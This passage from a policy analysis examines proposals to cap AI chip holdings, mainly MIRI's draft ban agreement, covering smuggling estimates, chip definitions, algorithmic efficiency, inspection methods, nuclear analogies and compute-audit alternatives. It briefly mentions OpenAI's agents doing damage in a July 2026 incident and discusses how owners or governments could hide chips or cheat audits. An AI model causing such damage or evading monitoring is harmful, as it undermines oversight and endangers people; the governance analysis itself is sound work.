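| 100,000 | $2.5–3.1 billion | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 1 month | Easy |

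Governments could probably find any group of chips large enough to reach 10^26 operations within a year. Groups of 100 to 1,000 chips are much too small for that, but governments would still have to look for them because they could pass MIRI's lower limit of 10^24 in one to ten months. MIRI is unsure whether governments could find them. A cap would therefore be much easier to enforce if its purpose were only to prevent training runs as large as today's largest.

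Authorities would have to rely mostly on paperwork and people to find those groups. Scher and colleagues suggest mandatory reports, distributors' sales records, interviews with technicians who build data centres, and protection for whistleblowers. They also consider having countries declare their sites in stages, with those holding more than 100,000 chips declared in the first 10 days and those holding more than 10,000 in the next 30. Staging would match what inspectors can do at first, but it would give a dishonest government more opportunity to hide its smaller sites.

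### Chips that have already gone missing

The best evidence of how well authorities can follow chips after a sale comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

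Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing. It then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, which gives about 700,000. The two estimates are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses. In particular, nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light, and the model uses a range of 10% to 80%.

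Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to the later estimate of 169,000. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). That sum would buy roughly 10,000 to 12,000 H100s.

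Records of chip holdings can be hard to reconcile. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA could catalogue only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China. But NVIDIA and Megaspeed apparently couldn't produce matching figures despite their close business relationship, and an international inspectorate would have to reconcile such figures for every large owner.

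Governments might lose track of a smaller share of chips under a holdings cap than they have under export controls. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, so smugglers mainly have to worry about authorities elsewhere. Under MIRI's agreement, the Chinese government would be looking for the chips too. But an American company now has no reason to hide chips it owns at home, and a cap would give some owners a reason. A government that wanted a secret project could also help owners hide their chips.

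Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so even a small share could matter. One dealer in China described an order of 2,000 chips, and another said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. If these were H100s, 2,000 would reach 10^24 operations in about two weeks, and 300 would take about three months. Even the larger order would need four years to reach 10^26.

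Some alleged schemes are much bigger. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, which Epoch AI estimates at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Used together, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks. But the prosecutors describe a network of brokers in the indictment, so the chips may have gone to many buyers. The prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million of the servers reached China.

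### Gaming cards and scattered chips

A cap has to define an AI chip, and gaming hardware makes this difficult. NVIDIA's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999. It performs at most about 210 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, a little over a fifth of an H100's peak. By that measure, 76 cards match 16 H100s. At the launch price, the cards would cost about $152,000, less than a third of the price of the H100s.

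The gaming cards are a poor substitute for H100s in training large models, because each has 32 gigabytes of memory rather than 80, and the connections between them are much slower. Excluding them from the definition would still leave a cheap way to own a lot of unmonitored computing power, but including them could require a gaming café with 80 high-end PCs to register with an international agency.

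Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition to an annex. They suggest that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Gaming cards use a different kind of memory, so the memory test would exclude them. Epoch AI also leaves them out of its estimates of the world's chip stock, which cover only dedicated AI chips from five large designers.

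A cap also limits the size of each group of chips but not the number of groups. A thousand laboratories with 16 H100s each could lawfully hold 16,000 between them without monitoring. In one data centre, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about six months.

Scattered chips are much harder to use for a single training run, because connections between cities are far slower than those inside a data centre. Researchers have partly overcome this with methods that let each site work alone for longer before sharing its results. In November 2024 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents.

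INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations by the parameter formula. That is six times MIRI's proposed threshold for requiring approval, but a sixteenth of its threshold for prohibiting training and less than one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Other projects of this kind have probably used more computation in the two years since. As written, MIRI's draft would count such a network as a single group of chips.

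Separate experiments can run on chips that aren't connected to each other. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^20 operations in a little over four hours, so a thousand small laboratories with that many chips each could test many ideas for better algorithms. The distillation experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues used 16 H100s, so it would not have exceeded MIRI's cap.

That experiment was possible because Alibaba had published the original model's weights, and a cap on chips can't undo that release. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up about 405 gigabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a person could run the model on one server and stay within even the limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

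MIRI accepts this for the models of 2025. But Scher and colleagues write that if someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. A cap of 16 chips would then be too high if one server could run the model. This is why MIRI wants an agreement before such a model exists.

### How the cap wears away

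Better algorithms let a smaller group of chips do the same work. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the size at which inspectors must monitor a group would fall by two-thirds each year. At the higher estimates discussed earlier, it would fall much faster. The table starts from a limit of 16 H100-equivalents and shows how low it would have to go to have the same effect.

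| Yearly efficiency gain | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time until the limit equals one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 years |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 years |
| 16-fold | 1.0 | 0.06 | 1.6 years |

At the sixfold rate, a single H100 would exceed the limit within two years, and a fast gaming PC would reach it about five months later. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Another improvement of that size would let about two H100s do the work of 16, possibly before inspectors noticed.

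Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. The chip cap therefore can't work for long without the agreement's restrictions on research.

Faster chips are a separate problem, and how serious it is depends on how the law is written. A limit of 16 chips of any kind would let someone own 16 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which together match the computing power of about 64 H100s at 16-bit precision and around 140 at 8-bit. A limit in H100-equivalents avoids this, but the allowed amount of computing power still gets cheaper. Computing power per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $250,000 by early 2028 and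 $125,000 by 2030. More people could then afford to exceed the limit, and authorities would have more groups of chips to find.

The groups of chips would also get physically smaller. The speed of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that continues, one chip will match 16 H100s around 2028, and perhaps sooner if speed is measured at 8-bit precision. Inspectors would then be looking for single chips instead of two servers full of them.

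H100-equivalents also understate improvements in inference, because they count only arithmetic speed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. An average H100-equivalent could therefore do almost 80% more of this work than a year before. A government worried about large numbers of AI agents would have to lower the cap to allow for this, or measure chips differently.

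MIRI's draft could slow the spread of hardware by letting its governing council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, with enough allowed to replace old ones and for "modest expansion". This would probably keep chips expensive and make them easier to track, but it would not limit improvements in algorithms.

### Who else would have to accept monitoring

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. The rest went to smaller AI developers and to uses including open-weight models, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Those systems took about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025, by outside estimates.

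A cap that covered every large group of chips would mostly cover computing outside the leading laboratories. This broad coverage would still be useful, because Meta could move chips from choosing advertisements to training a frontier model, and a rule that exempted advertising chips would miss the switch. Large companies could also bear the cost of inspections fairly easily. The greater risk to ordinary services is that inspectors might be unable to tell permitted work from prohibited training, in which case MIRI's draft would require the company to switch the chips off. For OpenAI, that could interrupt a service with around a billion users.

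Scientific computing is a harder case. Researchers use the same chips to simulate physics and the weather, although *If Anyone Builds It* infers from the growth of NVIDIA's revenue that AI accounts for the vast majority of their use. To distinguish AI from other work, the draft would let its technical body restrict the chips' speed, the connections between them or the precision of their calculations. A large simulation may need fast connections and high precision, so some of these restrictions could make the chips much less useful for science. Many research centres also keep AI chips alongside other computers. Under the draft, countries should avoid this, though Scher and colleagues say the separation isn't strictly necessary.

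The number of small sites could be a problem for inspectors too. At the end of 2025, organisations other than the five big owners held about 29% of the world's AI computing power, or 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Nobody has published a count of the groups of chips this includes. If a tenth of this computing power were in groups of 100 H100-equivalents, that tenth alone would make 5,800 groups, compared with the about 700 declared nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors.

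MIRI's main reply is that the limit would affect hardly any private individuals, because very few own more than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues add that nobody would cross it by accident with a few old games consoles. This is convincing for hobbyists as long as the limit stays at 16. Someone who owned a single H100, which costs about $30,000, or a PC with several gaming cards would be far below it. The reply is less convincing for university departments and small companies, some of which own more than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues don't think it would be very onerous for these owners to use their chips remotely, because cloud customers already work this way. They also note that the US government would have to pay compensation if it took the chips under its power to seize private property.

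The reply also leaves out people who rent chips. At $2 an hour per chip, a student can use 24 H100s for four hours for $192. Under MIRI's draft, the student wouldn't need a licence to hold them, but the chips would be in a declared facility where inspectors could check what ran on them. Many more people would experience the cap as renters than as owners.

A higher limit, such as 1,000 H100-equivalents, would reduce most of these burdens. Most university laboratories and small companies could probably keep their chips where they are, and inspectors would have far fewer sites to find. But that many chips could perform more than 10^24 operations in a month, so the higher limit would suit only an agreement that allowed much larger training runs than MIRI's does.

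## Why do ban advocates prefer to control hardware, and do their reasons hold?

Ban advocates want to control chips mainly because they want a prohibition that rival governments can enforce against each other. Their case combines four claims:

- A ban has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model.
- Rival governments can count and inspect chips, but can't trust each other's reported training totals.
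- Nobody knows how large a training run is safe, so a limit that is too low costs little and one that is too high could cost everything.
- Chips are scarce and few companies make them, so governments can control them now but may lose the chance.

Only the claims about inspection and scarcity support controlling hardware in particular. The other two support a strict limit on training equally well, and MIRI's draft agreement limits both hardware and training.

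### Stopping a model before it exists

MIRI warns that if a developer discovers a model is dangerous only after training it, the model may be impossible to contain. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* adds that a company that has spent heavily on a system will feel enormous pressure to use it, and that someone may leak or steal the system. The Hugging Face break-in supports their concern about timing because it happened during an internal test involving an unreleased model.

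Like a limit on chips, a limit on training can apply before a run begins. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their total training compute before pretraining, and MIRI itself lists early estimates as an advantage of training thresholds. A government could make it illegal to start a run above 10^24 operations without counting anyone's chips.

The ban advocates' best reply is that a rule on training compute depends on developers reporting honestly. A developer who ignores the rule could finish a training run before the authorities learn of it, but not without enough chips. This is a good reason to control chips as well as training, but not instead of it. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* points out that a company listed in a chip registry might be using its chips for many small projects or for one huge run. It suggests that large owners also register their training runs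 in advance.

A government that decides to break the agreement could still use monitored chips to do so. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that other countries might have little time to react. If governments instead dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing models. Their plan relies on inspectors noticing a violation and on other governments being willing to stop it.

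### Inspecting a rival's chips

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A ban therefore has to include China, and they expect each government to assume that the other is hiding something. An inspector who arrives after a training run has to rely largely on the developer's records to learn how many operations it took, but can count the chips directly, and another inspector can check that count.

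Rivals have accepted this kind of checking before. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on nuclear arsenals, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years.

Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are doing. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of MIRI's draft, describes three possible methods:

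- The chips could report their own work. This would give the most detail, but the owner might be a government able to tamper with them.
- Inspectors could limit the speed of connections between groups of, say, 64 chips. Chips training one large model have to exchange updates constantly, while chips answering users' questions need much less communication between groups. This would work less well if developers got better at training over slow connections.
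- The owner could declare what the chips had computed, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the work elsewhere to see whether the results match.

Scher calls this research early-stage and isn't sure which approach would work. His team's later report cites an estimate that chip features secure enough for this purpose would take two to five years to develop.

Scher also admits that small data centres and a ban on research would be hard to verify. If the American and Chinese governments knew inspectors were coming, each might move some chips and some of its best scientists to a secret site. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* overstates what today's chips allow when it describes Plan A as "trustless", meaning that neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. Plan A would eventually use chips that either government could halt remotely, but Alexander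 says the technology might not be ready in time.

The need for inspection is the strongest reason to prefer controlling hardware. Physical evidence greatly reduces the need for rival countries to trust each other, though it doesn't remove it. The argument is much weaker inside one country, where the authorities can demand a company's records, question its staff and punish it for lying. California's Attorney General, for example, has already subpoenaed OpenAI without needing a chip register.

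### Not knowing where danger begins

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that too low a limit would only hamper a few people's projects. That is fair if it refers to people who want to own nine H100s at home, but the agreement as a whole would have much larger downsides. MIRI accepts that a training limit set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", and Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to impose costs on industry and financial markets.

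Whether a strict limit on chip holdings is justified despite its drawbacks depends on the probability of disaster. If a higher limit would bring large benefits but add a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, which would outweigh most benefits. If the chance were one in ten billion, the expected loss would be less than one life.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, think nobody can supply a meaningful probability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that estimates can't be based on similar past events or a precise model, since neither exists, so they are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs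 that reasonable people can reject.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. These are still personal judgements, so they don't answer the objection about method, but they make it hard to dismiss the risk as the worry of one small group.

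Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce the uncertainty through research. They compare the risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements ruled out an impact. But unlike observing an asteroid, learning about advanced AI by building more capable models can increase the danger being measured. That objection doesn't apply to studying existing models, which MIRI's draft would mostly allow.

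Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the premise that superintelligence would be catastrophic. They expect organisations to give AI important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important work, and they think engineers can learn to detect deception. The events of July 2026 are evidence against relying on gradual adoption, since OpenAI's agents did damage before anyone had trusted them with such responsibilities. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary defences can limit the harm. One incident doesn't show what would happen with a far more capable system.

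Uncertainty about where danger begins supports a low limit whether the law measures chip holdings or training compute. Someone who fully accepts MIRI's view of the risk therefore needs another reason to limit chip holdings instead of training compute.

### A chance that may pass

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the supply chain. Scher guesses that about three factories make the main processing component of all leading AI chips. Inspectors could watch a few factories much more easily than they could watch every researcher with a new idea.

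Ban advocates think this advantage will shrink for several reasons. Companies keep selling more chips, which inspectors would have to find later. Scher and colleagues think governments probably don't have large secret data centres yet, but may build them as they recognise AI's strategic importance. Better algorithms will also make small groups of chips more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even during a ban, people could learn something about intelligence just by studying existing models, and use it to invent more efficient methods.

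AI that does its own research would make enforcement harder still. Inspectors could interview a few thousand human researchers, but not copies of a model running on hidden chips. They would have to find out whether anyone was running such a model, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so this part of the warning is more pressing now than when Scher gave his talk in August 2025.

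Kapoor and Narayanan draw the opposite conclusion from some of the same facts. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that a policy based on one scarce input is brittle, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. They also say rivals can match the best models within months. They would focus instead on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software, and tighten screening of orders for synthetic biological materials.

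Their argument that rivals will catch up is weaker against a global ban than against export controls, because competitors would have less to copy if the leading companies stopped making more capable models. Cheaper training is a serious problem for any chip limit, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues reply that resilience may not be enough when attacking is much easier than defending, as it may be with biological weapons. That is a good reason not to rely on resilience alone, but governments could invest in it whether or not they control chips.

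The urgency also supports a register of chips more clearly than it supports a cap. A register would preserve the option of a ban, and *If Anyone Builds It* recommends that governments start tracking chips even if they aren't yet convinced of the danger. A cap would impose most of its burdens immediately, before governments had agreed that it was necessary.

### Are AI chips like nuclear material?

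Supporters of chip controls often compare them with controls on uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that both chips and nuclear material have civilian and military uses, require large investments, can be counted or measured, and come from a concentrated supply chain.

The closest comparison to an AI chip is a centrifuge, which enriches uranium as a chip processes data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore compares a data centre to an enrichment plant. Inspectors of either would want to know how many machines it has and what they are producing. According to Aguirre, chips have one advantage over uranium, because manufacturers can build security features into them. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop working when its licence for a certain amount of computation runs out.

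Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they don't give off radiation, which inspectors can use to find nuclear material at a border and help identify it. A finished model is even harder to control, because anyone with its weights can copy them. Physics also sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability falls rapidly every year.

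Uranium and AI chips differ most in their civilian uses. The main civilian use of large amounts of uranium is generating electricity, and inspectors can watch the power station without knowing what anyone does with the power. AI chips can be used for a medical model, a weather simulation, a chatbot or a prohibited training run. To tell these apart, inspectors have to examine the computing itself, which may involve customers' data and companies' secrets.

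Chemical weapons controls may be a better comparison in this respect, because many of the chemicals used to make the weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers such chemicals and lets one country request an inspection of a suspicious site in another. MIRI's draft includes inspections modeled on these.

The history of nuclear diplomacy also suggests why a chip agreement might fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a US proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and, according to one of the studies, saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might object to a chip agreement for the same reason, because most of the world's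 AI computing power is in the United States. To avoid this objection, MIRI proposes giving both governments a veto and accepts that the United States would give up its lead.

Most other countries would have no veto. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. MIRI's draft similarly offers access to permitted AI services. Countries might still resent two governments deciding what computing everyone else may do.

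Scher thinks governments would have less reason to cheat than they do with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner too. But this would deter only governments that believe it. A government that expected to control a superintelligence would have a very strong reason to cheat.

Nuclear treaties have also allowed some activities that inspectors would struggle to detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests because countries had difficulty detecting them from abroad. MIRI, by contrast, proposes a cap of 16 H100s even though it admits that authorities probably couldn't reliably monitor groups of chips that small. A cap closer to 10,000 chips would follow the nuclear precedent better, but it would allow much larger secret training runs than MIRI wants.

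### Ownership, privacy and power

Alexander answers the charge that chip controls would create a surveillance state by comparing Plan A to the rules for medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, yet the medicine is still cheap. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how strictly they are regulated.

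This is a convincing defence of registering factories and large data centres. It is less convincing as a defence of MIRI's draft, which could make universities move their chips and would restrict what researchers may study. Plan A would also restrict freedom, and Alexander acknowledges that it would ban training new open-weight models after 2030.

Privacy depends on what inspectors need to see. Aguirre thinks inspectors could rely on technical measurements without access to models or data. Under MIRI's draft agreement, they would also see the code and data of medium-sized training runs. They couldn't take the data away, but Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's risks.

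Controls built into chips create another danger. The opinion article *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* warns that governments tend to extend such tools beyond their original purpose. For example, police might introduce facial recognition to find missing children and later use it for mass surveillance. Similarly, a government that could switch off chips to stop a dangerous training run might also switch off those of a newspaper or a political opponent.

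Some people who worry about government power still prefer hardware controls. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that hardware controls interfere less with individual rights than controls on software or publishing. It also argues that an objective measure such as total operations is fairer to small companies than a licensing agency, which may favour established firms. MIRI's draft would lose much of both advantages, because it restricts research and gives inspectors discretion over medium-sized training runs.

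The restrictions on research raise constitutional questions in the United States. Scher mentions the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The main court case testing this principle ended before a higher court ruled on it, so it is unclear whether it is constitutional. A chip cap looks less intrusive than a research ban, but MIRI's draft depends on both.

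Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting powerful AI to a few supervised organisations would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest limiting abuse through shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

That reply works only if someone could control a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is impossible with anything like current methods. If they are right, the danger is extinction rather than a human dictator. People who think a superintelligence is unlikely have even less reason to accept the comparison, because to them the agreement creates a powerful new authority to prevent something that probably wouldn't happen.

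Plan A is meant to spread power by making companies publish their algorithms and giving other countries a share of computing capacity. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the restrictions without these protections. The safeguards in MIRI's draft could be dropped too, so who can overrule the inspectors matters as much as the number of chips.

### Why others choose lighter rules

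Heim and Koessler prefer training thresholds because they want a first filter rather than a ban. Covering a harmless model is a fairly small mistake for a filter. They argue that most AI rules shouldn't depend on training compute at all.

They also want governments to revise the threshold as evidence accumulates, and to raise it if large models turn out to pose limited risks. This is reasonable if mistakes are usually recoverable, but MIRI's position starts from the possibility that there will be no recovering from the first serious one.

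Kapoor and Narayanan would go further in avoiding restrictions, though they support transparency and audits. They think a government needs a stronger justification when it acts before harm occurs, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. MIRI's draft would impose restrictions before harm occurs, including on many people who have no intention of building a superintelligence. It wouldn't necessarily bypass democratic procedures, since legislatures could debate and approve it.

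### Auditing how companies use their chips

A third approach would let companies keep large numbers of chips but limit how much of that computing power they use to improve AI. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind Plan A, responded with proposals for the United States. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options:

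- Pause improvements to frontier models temporarily, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing to serve outside customers.
- Require companies to use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety work, publishing almost all the code and results of the safety work.
- Allow companies to automate AI research only with older models, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
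- Set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors enforce it.

The 70% and 25% minimums would leave 5% for everything else. Auditors would check the split, and the government would adjust it based on how quickly models were improving. Unlike a training-compute threshold, the split would cover experiments and small training runs. It would also let customers keep using AI, and publishing the safety work would discourage companies from using it as cover for improving their models.

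But a percentage limit doesn't prevent large training runs. OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 5% of that is 85,000. These would perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks at 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak. The company could also buy more chips and do more research without changing the percentage, so the proposal needs regular measurements of capability.

This approach is also far from MIRI's. In the example of a 1% monthly risk limit, a company that stayed at the limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

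Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how the audits could work. A company would log every job on its chips, including how long it ran, who started it and what kind of chip it used. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into those that might improve the company's models and those that wouldn't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the results.

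In their example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its computing to improve its models. Under the limits, that share falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. They suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks California's SB 53 already requires, and later publish the reports under rules with real penalties for lying.

A company could cheat by using chips outside the audit or by describing capability research as safety work. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would be reliable if companies were under strong pressure to cheat, but they believe stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, the error for OpenAI would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That might be acceptable for a policy meant to slow research, but not for one meant to prevent every training run above 10^24 operations.

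Lifland and colleagues think the United States could usefully begin a slowdown alone, because Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. This is compatible with MIRI's view that a ban has to include China, since even a brief slowdown can be worthwhile, while a ban fails if anyone continues.

### How much depends on wanting a ban?

Governments can want to control chips without wanting to ban superintelligence. The United States restricts chip exports partly to stay ahead of China, and Plan A would register chips while allowing AI to improve gradually. Some ban advocates, such as Miotti and Aguirre, also do not propose a cap on chip holdings.

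A cap as low as 16 chips makes sense only if the goal is to prohibit even small training runs. If 100 H100s ran unnoticed for ten months, they could complete a training run of 10^24 operations. Missing that run would matter little to a regulator concerned only with the most powerful models, because the resulting model would probably be far behind the leaders, but the cap in MIRI's draft is meant to prevent such runs.

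Wanting a ban isn't enough to justify so low a cap either. It would take 1,000 H100s almost 80 years to complete a training run that exceeds Aguirre's limit of 10^27 operations. A government that adopted this limit could leave groups of chips that size unmonitored, at least until better algorithms made a lower one necessary.
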